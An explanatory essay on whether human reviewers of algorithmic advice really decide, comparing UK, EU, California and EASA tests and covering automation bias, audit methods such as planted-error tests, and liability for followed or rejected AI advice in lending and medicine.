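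The two hypothetical loan officers who each refused the same 30 applicants would get different results under the British test. One read every file, so her involvement was probably meaningful. The other copied the recommendations, so his decisions were probably automated in law, even though he clicked to confirm each one. The purpose test in the AI Act isn't designed to distinguish between them. The British test also clearly covers routing, because there is no human involvement when software refuses everyone below a cutoff and no officer sees the files.

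The rule is harder to apply when an officer does see the file. The bank usually holds the evidence, and much of it shows only that she could have disagreed, because she had the file open, had the authority to do so, and had attended a course. None of this shows whether she ever changed her mind.

An officer can also take part conscientiously and still be swayed. The physicians in Pakistan were meaningfully involved by most of the regulator's factors, yet flawed advice lowered their scores. The test of meaningful involvement is still worth keeping, since an active reviewer at least has a chance to catch an error, but meeting it does not show that the reviewer's decision was her own.

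### California: has technology replaced the person?

California's privacy regulator adopted a similar test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people about it in advance, explain on request how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

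The rules define "substantially replaces" narrowly, as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside these rules, however often she follows the output.

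An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a decision by serving as a key factor in it. That wording would have included a credit score that an officer considered carefully and that usually determined the outcome. The final version excludes such a score because the officer reviews it. The change spared many businesses that make modest use of scores, but it also removed the part of the rule that came closest to addressing how much a score influences a decision.

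California's list is clearer than the British standard, so it is easier for a business to plan how to meet it, including how to do so as cheaply as possible. A manager could train reviewers, put the relevant documents on their screens and give them written authority to disagree, then set a target of 60 files an hour. That pace should fail the second requirement, because nobody can analyse a loan file properly in a minute, but the rule sets no minimum time and a regulator would have to prove what the reviewers did.

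The rules also cover fewer financial and healthcare decisions than their wording suggests. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws already cover, so many bank loans and hospital decisions fall outside it. The test may therefore matter more for landlords and employers than for lenders.

### European aviation: which tasks does the software take over?

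The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. The levels use the same four functions as Parasuraman and colleagues' model.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Supports the choice of what to do | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Decides and acts under a person's direction | Can check each decision and step in |
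| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Monitors, and steps in when needed |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Steps in mainly when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None during operation |

EASA draws the line between advice and decision between Levels 1B and 2A. A tool that recommends a new route, which a manager must then adopt and carry out, is at Level 1B. If the tool chose the route and sent it to the aircraft while she watched, it would be at Level 2, even if she could cancel every change. EASA therefore distinguishes a person who decides with help from one who oversees a decision, a difference that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to obscure.

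In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, where a person takes part in each task or supervises it, and EASA designed them to match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Leaving Level 3 for later makes sense because most methods for checking such systems still assume human supervision.

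These levels are limited because a system's level can change even when the influence of its advice hardly does. TCAS is an example, although EASA's AI levels don't formally apply to it because it uses fixed rules. When a pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, TCAS would be at 1B, because the system gives the advice and the pilot acts on it. When the Airbus autopilot flies the same manoeuvre, the arrangement looks more like 2B. In both cases, the pilot must follow the advice and the aircraft should climb or descend the same way.

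Habit can have the same effect as a duty. A tool stays at level 1B even if a traffic manager accepts every suggestion within two seconds, because the levels describe how designers have divided the tasks. The levels are useful to an engineer, who needs to know what happens if the person does nothing. They are less useful for finding out whether the person's decision ever differs from the software's.

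### One score, followed 97 percent of the time

Suppose a bank's software scores applicants for personal loans and recommends approval or refusal. An officer responds to each recommendation, and officers follow 97 percent of them.

The override rate alone can't show who decides. At a rate of 3%, officers depart from the advice in 30 of every 1,000 applications. If the advice is wrong in 30 cases, they may be catching every mistake. If it is wrong in 50, they must be following at least 20 wrong recommendations, even if every override is correct. If they override at random, they will catch only one or two of the 50 on average.

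The FDA and EASA have no authority over bank loans, and much of a bank's data would fall outside California's rules because of federal law. The table therefore applies the reasoning behind each test to the same score.

| Test | Advice if | Decision, or regulated system, if | What the 97 percent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: can the user check it? | The officer can see the inputs, the method and its limits, and has time to review them | She sees only "refuse", or has to answer at once | Nothing, because the test concerns what she could check |
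| EU AI Act: what is it for? | Never, for a score that profiles a person | The provider intends it for judging a person's creditworthiness | Nothing, because it would be high-risk at 50 percent too |
| UK: was a person meaningfully involved? | She weighs the whole file and is able to disagree | She confirms recommendations as a matter of routine | A reason to examine how officers handled the 970 cases in which they agreed |
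| California: has it replaced the person? | She understands the score, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result | Any of those three is missing | A reason to check whether she really analyses each file |
| EASA: who performs the task? | She makes the choice and carries it out | The software chooses and sends the letter while she supervises | Nothing, because the levels describe how the work is divided |

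## Making human review able to change the outcome

The bank whose officers follow 97 percent of recommendations could pass most of those tests even if the officers never caught a mistake. Suppose a credit agency has mixed up a man's record with that of a namesake who went bankrupt, so the software recommends refusing him a loan. Whether an officer can correct the recommendation depends on how the bank has set up her job.

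### What a reviewer needs

The officer needs information that the system lacks, such as the man's past addresses or what he says in a phone call, because the refusal looks correct if she sees only the agency's record. She needs time to examine that information and the competence to notice that he has never lived in the city where the bankruptcy happened. She also needs the authority to stop the refusal, and she must not expect to be worse off for using it.

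Having plenty of one of these five doesn't make up for lacking another. If each were present in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only 33 percent.

The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. A person's category determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

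Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets were based on how many they issued, and many passed them on without a proper review.

Reviewers may also have little desire to correct the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. According to the EDPS, they were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving them more time would probably not have changed that. If a bank wants its officers to catch unfair refusals, it has to tell them that fairness is part of their job and not penalize them for the loans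 they approve as a result.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds in the necessary measures or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14*, those measures must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

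- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

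Together, the two articles deal fairly well with competence and authority but are weaker on the rest. The officer is entitled to understand the system, but neither article entitles her to facts about the applicant that the system lacks. Neither sets a minimum time for a review or expressly protects an officer whose manager thinks she disagrees with the system too often, although a court might read some of this into the duty to support her.

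In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that only the provider has to enable awareness of the bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace and partly because of conditions there. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a bank from giving each officer 200 files a day. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't reliably prevent the bias.

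A regulator would find a breach hard to prove, because showing that an officer relied too much on the software would require knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows what that was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is still no clear standard for effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

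### Green's critique, and a reply

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the promise of this unreliable check makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, and that front-line staff may then take the blame for its errors.

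Suppose a public agency wants to buy software that wrongly flags 30 percent of honest benefit claimants as fraudulent. The agency would struggle to defend using the software alone. Adding a human reviewer makes the purchase sound reasonable, but if she catches only one in five of the wrong flags, 24 percent of honest claimants are still treated as fraudulent. In Green's view, the agency should have rejected or repaired the software, and the oversight rule helped it avoid doing so.

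Psychological research gives some support to this worry. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that human involvement reduces the risks. A patient may trust an AI's diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor's approval did not make it more accurate.

But reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose research both Green and In-Mind cite, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some of the risk scores that staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This may be because they knew what the caller had reported and could look into the family's history themselves.

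Green accepts that some designs may help, such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice. His main proposal is that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show that its planned oversight works. The hotline study, which shows that some reviewers can correct a system, is compatible with this proposal, because an agency that believes its own staff can do the same should be able to demonstrate it.

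### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation is probably the best-known remedy, but results from recent trials differ on how much it helps. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. The trial randomly assigned them either to see the model's analysis before giving their own, or to answer first and revise afterwards. In both groups, the model then compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences.

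Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85 percent when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, reports that participants deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, especially when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

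The two results are consistent if answering before seeing the advice makes people defer less to both good and bad advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model alone scored close to 90 percent, so deferring to it usually led to the right answer. They also did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how well either order protects against wrong advice. This method should therefore help a bank most where its system often makes mistakes that its officers could have caught.

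Everett and colleagues found that a language model can also repeat the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 3 percent of cases when the model went first and in 48 percent when the physician did. A physician may take this overlap as confirmation, even though the model had already received her answer. Software can avoid this by generating the model's analysis before the model receives hers, and hiding it until she has finished.

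Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first added an average of 92 seconds per case, a little more than in the lung-scan studies described earlier. The method can't work when advice is useful for only a few seconds, as in a cockpit.

### A second reader

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. The EDPS describes two versions of this. In the sequential version, the second reviewer checks the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing the other's view, and someone settles any disagreement. The parallel version takes more organising, but it stops the second reviewer from deferring to the first.

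Two readers catch less than twice as many of the software's errors as one, and the second reader adds less when both tend to miss the same hard cases. Suppose each reader catches 60 percent of the errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would catch 84 percent. But suppose half the errors are easy ones that each reader catches 90 percent of the time, and half are hard ones that each catches 30 percent of the time. Each reader still catches 60 percent overall, but together they catch only 75 percent.

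An organisation can make two reviewers' mistakes less alike by hiding the advice from one of them or giving her different information, for example from a phone call with the applicant. It still has to pay for two reviews and the time spent resolving disagreements, so few banks would do this for every loan. Article 14 of the AI Act requires two reviewers only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for uses such as policing and border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

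### Warnings on individual cases

A physician can't tell from a general warning about automation bias which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

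One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. According to the trial's registry entry, the software produces this rating by averaging confidence scores from three language models made by different companies. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

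The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, errors in the advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The warnings may therefore recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and the true effect could be quite small. The method needs three extra ratings per case and very little of the physician's time.

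The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't separate rejecting bad advice from accepting good advice. The physicians also saw both warnings together, so either one might have produced the whole effect. And the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Other models may find it easier to spot an inserted error than one ChatGPT would make by itself, because models trained on similar text may share its misconceptions. (The trial is a preprint from June 2026, so it has not yet been through peer review.)

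The warnings would also look less reliable in an ordinary clinic, for the same reason that sepsis alerts do. Suppose a red light appears for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80 percent of red lights are justified, but if one in ten is wrong, only 31 percent are. Physicians may then learn to ignore the red lights, or stop checking recommendations that aren't marked red.

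Showing the model's reasoning can also help a reviewer find a specific mistake. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians were better at finding and correcting a language model's errors when they could see the reasoning behind its diagnosis. The benefit seems to depend on the reviewer's competence. In the skin study, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong, while experienced physicians' accuracy held steady. A bank should therefore be cautious about giving fluent explanations to new officers, who may not know enough to question them.

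### Limits on caseload

Polish advisers and Robodebt staff had too many cases or too strong an incentive to finish them, but neither example shows how much a lower caseload would have helped. If an organisation with a fixed number of staff spends longer on some cases, it has to leave others unreviewed.

Suppose ten officers have 4,800 minutes between them each day, and 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong. They can review 960 files for five minutes each or 480 files for ten.

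| Time per file | Files reviewed | Wrong recommendations among them | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 960 | 48 | 30% | about 14 |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 24 | 70% | about 17 |

With these figures, the officers catch more errors by reading half as many files properly. If they could catch 40 percent of errors in five minutes, they would find about 19, more than at the slower pace. In general, reviewing half as many files catches more errors only if doubling the time spent on each file more than doubles the share of errors caught. A bank can check this by running the planted-error test described below at both speeds. It can also improve the slower option by choosing files where an error is more likely or would do more harm, instead of picking half at random.

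### Sampling automatic approvals

A bank also needs somebody to look at applications that its software approves without review. Suppose the software approves 10,000 a month this way, and 100 of them should have gone to an officer. If officers read a random 200, they will find two of these mistakes on average, with a 13 percent chance of finding none. Reading about 300 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

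Sampling can therefore estimate how often the software is wrong, but it corrects very few individual cases. The EDPS adds that the review usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and that a small sample can miss errors concentrated in one group. The bank can draw extra cases from small groups and from applications where the software's predictions were least certain, as long as it adjusts for this when calculating the overall error rate.

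At ten minutes a file, reviewing 200 files a month takes about 33 hours. That time is largely wasted if the officers know that the software approved every file in the sample, because they will expect to find nothing wrong. Mixing the sample with ordinary files and hiding the software's decision gives them a reason to read carefully. The same method works for automatic refusals, where it can directly help the people in the sample if an officer reads the file before the refusal letter goes out.

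### Audit step 1: change only the advice

A bank can begin to find out whether its reviewers can change an outcome by measuring how much advice influences their decisions on old cases. It takes 100 closed applications, removes the names and gives each one to two officers who have never seen it. One officer, chosen at random, sees the advice "refuse" and the other sees "approve". Every officer gets a mixture of the two across their cases.

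If the officers refuse 82 percent of the files when the advice is "refuse" and 24 percent of the same files when it is "approve", the influence of the advice is 58 percentage points. With 100 decisions for each type of advice, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 47 to 69 points.

The average can hide where the influence occurs. Before the test, senior officers should therefore judge the files without any advice and separate the clear ones from the borderline ones. The results might look like this:

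| Files | Refused when advised "refuse" | Refused when advised "approve" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 borderline | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 50 clear | 74% | 38% | 36 points |
| All 100 | 82% | 24% | 58 points |

The 36-point difference on clear files is more worrying than the 80-point difference on borderline ones. A competent officer could defend either answer on a borderline file, and so has little reason to resist the advice. But on a clear file, one of the two pieces of advice must be wrong, and an officer who read the file carefully would give the same answer whichever advice they received.

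The bank should tell officers that the files are closed and that some of the advice is wrong. Officers will probably then take more care than usual, so the advice is likely to influence their normal decisions more than it does in the test.

### Audit step 2: plant known errors in test cases

The bank then measures how often officers catch errors by giving them test files in which the advice is based on a known mistake, such as an income with a digit missing or a debt that belongs to someone else. An insurer could run the same test with requests that meet its criteria but come with a recommendation to deny.

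If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 percent. The 95 percent interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50),

or roughly 46 to 74 percent. The officers may therefore be missing more than half of such errors or only about a quarter. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent. Fifty errors shared among ten officers are also far too few to grade any one of them.

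The test must include plenty of files with correct advice, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. If the bank adds 450 such files and officers wrongly reject 45 of them, it knows that they caught 60 percent of the errors and rejected 10 percent of the correct advice. The extra files also make the test more like real work, where errors are rarer and officers have less reason to stay alert. At ten minutes each, the 500 files would take about 83 hours.

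Airports test security screeners with software that adds fake weapons to the X-ray images they examine and tells them at once whether they caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this kind of testing to keep reviewers attentive.

However, a bank or hospital must not plant false advice in live cases. The airport can do it safely because the weapon doesn't exist, so a miss harms nobody. False advice about a real person can harm them, because the test reveals something only when some reviewers follow the advice. If reviewers caught 60 percent of the planted errors, the other 40 percent would lead to a wrongful refusal or the wrong treatment. The bank could reverse a refusal later, but by then the applicant might have lost the flat he wanted to buy, and a hospital may not be able to reverse the harm at all. Staff who learned that their employer sometimes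 sent them false advice would also have good reason to reject correct advice. To test people during ordinary work, a bank can add an invented applicant to the queue and make sure no letter goes out.

### Audit step 3: compare overrides with later outcomes

The bank has to wait and see what happens to the loans to learn whether officers are right when they depart from the advice on real applications, because test files can't show this. Suppose officers approved 100 applicants whom the software would have refused and whose estimated risk of default averaged 28 percent. Two years later, 15 have defaulted, a rate below the bank's 20 percent threshold.

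The officers seem to have chosen well, but the software may have overestimated the risk of everyone with such scores. If the bank also approved some similar applicants at random, as suggested earlier, it can compare the two groups. A default rate of 28 percent among the random approvals would suggest that the officers picked the better risks, while a rate of 15 percent would suggest that the model overestimated the whole group's risk and the officers' choices added nothing.

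This step can't cover applicants whom officers refused against the software's advice, but the bank could ask a second officer to look at a sample of those refusals before the letters go out.

### Audit step 4: check the time spent on each case

The last step uses records that most organisations already have. The bank first asks a few experienced officers to review some files thoroughly and notes how long they take. It then looks at how long its staff spend on each live file, not just the average. If an officer spends one minute on each of 80 files and 16 minutes on each of another 20, her average is four minutes, but she has barely looked at most of her cases.

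A very short review time, such as Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per denial, shows that the review was bad, but long reviews can be bad too. The bank should also check whether officers work faster just before a deadline, and whether the fastest ones catch fewer planted errors.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. We can't tell from that figure, or from the bank's 97 percent, how independent people's judgement was. An auditor can find out by following the four audit steps, as the example of two imaginary bank branches with the same override rate shows.

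| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Influence of advice on clear files | 4 points | 70 points |
| Planted errors caught | 88% | 12% |
| Defaults among loans approved against advice | 9% | 27% |
| Typical time per file | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |

Officers in both branches rarely override the software, in branch A because it is usually right and in branch B because they hardly read the files. Officers in branch A do step in when the software is wrong. A manager who saw only the first row might try to improve both branches by requiring an override rate of at least 6 percent. Officers in branch A would then have to reject advice they believe is right, and those in branch B could meet the target by rejecting a few more recommendations at random.

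## Who answers when advice is followed or ignored

Even a reviewer who does well in every audit will sometimes follow bad advice or reject good advice, and somebody may be hurt. In a hospital, the clinician is the obvious person to blame because her name is in the record, although the hospital chose the software and a separate company built it.

### Four combinations

To win a negligence claim, a patient normally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care, roughly what a competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A court should therefore judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time, not by whether the advice turned out to be right.

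| Advice | Clinician | Likely result | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The patient gets the right treatment | Usually nothing, and if she does badly anyway, the decision is hard to call careless |
| Right | Rejects it | The illness goes untreated | Did the clinician have a good reason to disagree, and would treatment have prevented the injury? |
| Wrong | Follows it | The patient gets the wrong treatment, or none | Would a careful clinician have noticed the mistake? |
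| Wrong | Rejects it | The patient avoids harm | Usually nothing, even if the clinician's reason was bad |

A doctor can be wrong without being negligent. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag because the spot looks exactly like a common scanner fault, her colleagues may testify that they would have done the same. But a doctor who prescribes a drug despite an allergy recorded in the patient's chart can't defend herself by saying that software recommended it, because a careful doctor would have read the chart.

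The standard of care also changes as tools spread. Courts traditionally compared a physician's conduct with what other physicians normally do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would do, which still depends partly on common practice. When few hospitals have software that detects brain bleeds, a radiologist who works without it is not careless. Once most have it, an expert may testify that a careful radiologist would have used it and had a reason for dismissing its flag. She can still disagree with the software, and if most of its flags are false, careful practice includes dismissing many of them.

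### What mock jurors think

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers from March 2020. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans.

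| Physician gave | AI recommended | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Large dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Large dose | Large dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Large dose | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the AI's advice changed participants' rating of a physician by 1.22 points when the dose was the same. Giving the standard dose instead of the large one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants rated a physician who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

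By 2023 the effect of the advice was 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, and the pattern is the same. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The smaller effect suggests that it shrank instead, though the participants came from different survey panels.

Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians rated accepting either recommendation about 6, but rejecting the standard dose only 5.3. So experts may be at least as inclined as jurors to favour a doctor who agreed with the software.

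These ratings are not verdicts. Participants read one short story about one cancer, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate.

Later experiments measured judgements of fault more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had found the abnormality. They were less likely to do so when told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

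In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's team varied how many times the radiologist read a brain scan. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault if she had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and 53 percent if she had read it twice. The second reading did not help the patient, so the jurors were apparently giving credit for visible effort. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

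### How fear of blame turns advice into a rule

Suppose a needless follow-up scan does a patient 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 9. By the earlier threshold formula, a radiologist should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 1 / 10, or 10 percent. But if she overrules a flag and misses a bleed, a lawsuit might do her the equivalent of another 40 units of harm. If she counts that as well, her threshold falls to 1 / 50, or 2 percent.

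If one flag in 20 is correct, the average flagged patient has a 5 percent chance of a bleed. A radiologist who thought only of her patients would order a scan if the image raised that chance above 10 percent. If she also feared blame for ignoring a flag, she would order one unless the image lowered the chance below 2 percent, so she would follow most flags even though no one had told her to. Regulators studied collision advisories before requiring pilots to follow them, but nobody has checked whether patients benefit when radiologists follow most flags out of fear.

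Hospitals can add to the pressure on doctors to agree. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice norms to reach doctors partly through hospital policies and insurers' risk management. If a hospital requires doctors to give a written reason each time they reject a flag, but not when they accept one, agreeing is both safer and quicker for them.

The experiment with error rates suggests that jurors will judge a radiologist less harshly for ignoring an AI flag if they learn that 19 of every 20 flags are false. A hospital that measures the rate of false flags among its own patients can give its radiologists evidence to justify disagreeing with the AI. It could also ask radiologists for a short reason when they accept a flag, in a random sample of cases, so that disagreeing isn't the only choice that takes extra work.

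### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computer also stopped protecting the aircraft against stalling, or losing lift. A pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started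 again. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes of the flight 447 crash, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article, according to which an earlier Airbus would protect people from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The two junior pilots on flight 447 had spent most of their careers in aircraft of this kind, mainly monitoring the systems, so they lacked the practice they needed to handle a failure of the automation.

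In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem, and Air France had not trained its crews for it. The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. Both companies said they would appeal. The ruling shows that courts can hold companies responsible rather than pilots, but it came 17 years after the crash, and the two fines of €225,000 each come to about €2,000 for each person who died.

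Elish accepts that operators don't always absorb the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians couldn't see the fault, which investigators traced to the software. Her article is about public perceptions, not legal liability. Still, a loan officer who handles 200 files a day with a confirm button is in a similar position to her operators, because the bank can point to the officer's signature when a refusal turns out to be wrong.

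### The case for a named person

Individuals should still sometimes answer for what a system does. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. A doctor who has to sign for a decision has a reason to refuse a tool she can't check, and a hospital that needs her signature has a reason to listen to her. If nobody signs, responsibility may be spread so thinly among programmers, managers and suppliers that none of them feels it.

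A large company can pay a €225,000 fine without anyone in it having to work differently, and corporate punishment can also seem inadequate to victims. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on flight 447, told the Associated Press that he wanted prison sentences for the companies' executives at the time (Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026)).

This is a good argument for naming a person, but not necessarily the last person in the chain. An answerable person makes an institution more careful only if she can change what it does. The manager who set the alert threshold or the daily caseload can do that more easily than the nurse who answers the alerts. Italy has taken a step in this direction with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which companies as well as individuals can be liable. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* says the decree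 makes it a crime to omit required safeguards and human oversight for high-risk AI when the omission endangers life or safety.

### What reaches the maker

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself, for example by ignoring repeated complaints about a tool. But if the doctor and hospital were both careful, an injured patient may have to seek compensation from the software's maker.

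The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. A patient seeking compensation must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

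The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover an e-book that contains the wrong dose. It should cover software that calculates the wrong dose from a patient's weight. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose in a paragraph of text is harder to classify, because its maker could argue that the paragraph is information, but a patient could reply that defective software produced it.

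One wrong answer doesn't prove that a product is defective. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Sepsis software openly sold as catching 60 percent of cases will miss 40 in every 100 even when it works as described. To show a defect, a patient whose case was missed would need further evidence, such as an update that had lowered the detection rate to 30 percent.

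The Directive helps patients, who would struggle to find such evidence alone. Once a patient has made her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage (Faegre Drinker, 2025). If a defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage, the court also presumes that it caused the damage. Courts can also make these presumptions when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and DataGuidance notes that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

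The Directive helps an injured patient most when a careful doctor follows wrong advice. If the doctor rejects correct advice, the software has worked properly, so any claim is against the doctor and the hospital.

Software on the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for years. Britain may make a similar change. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to bring software and AI under the UK's strict liability rules. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

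### When the loss is money

The Directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not financial loss or discrimination alone. A loan applicant wrongly rejected by a bank therefore can't use it against the company that made the model. The applicant has to rely on the bank's own duties, such as the duties to explain a refusal and not to discriminate. There is usually no contract between them yet, so the applicant can't claim that the bank promised to lend.

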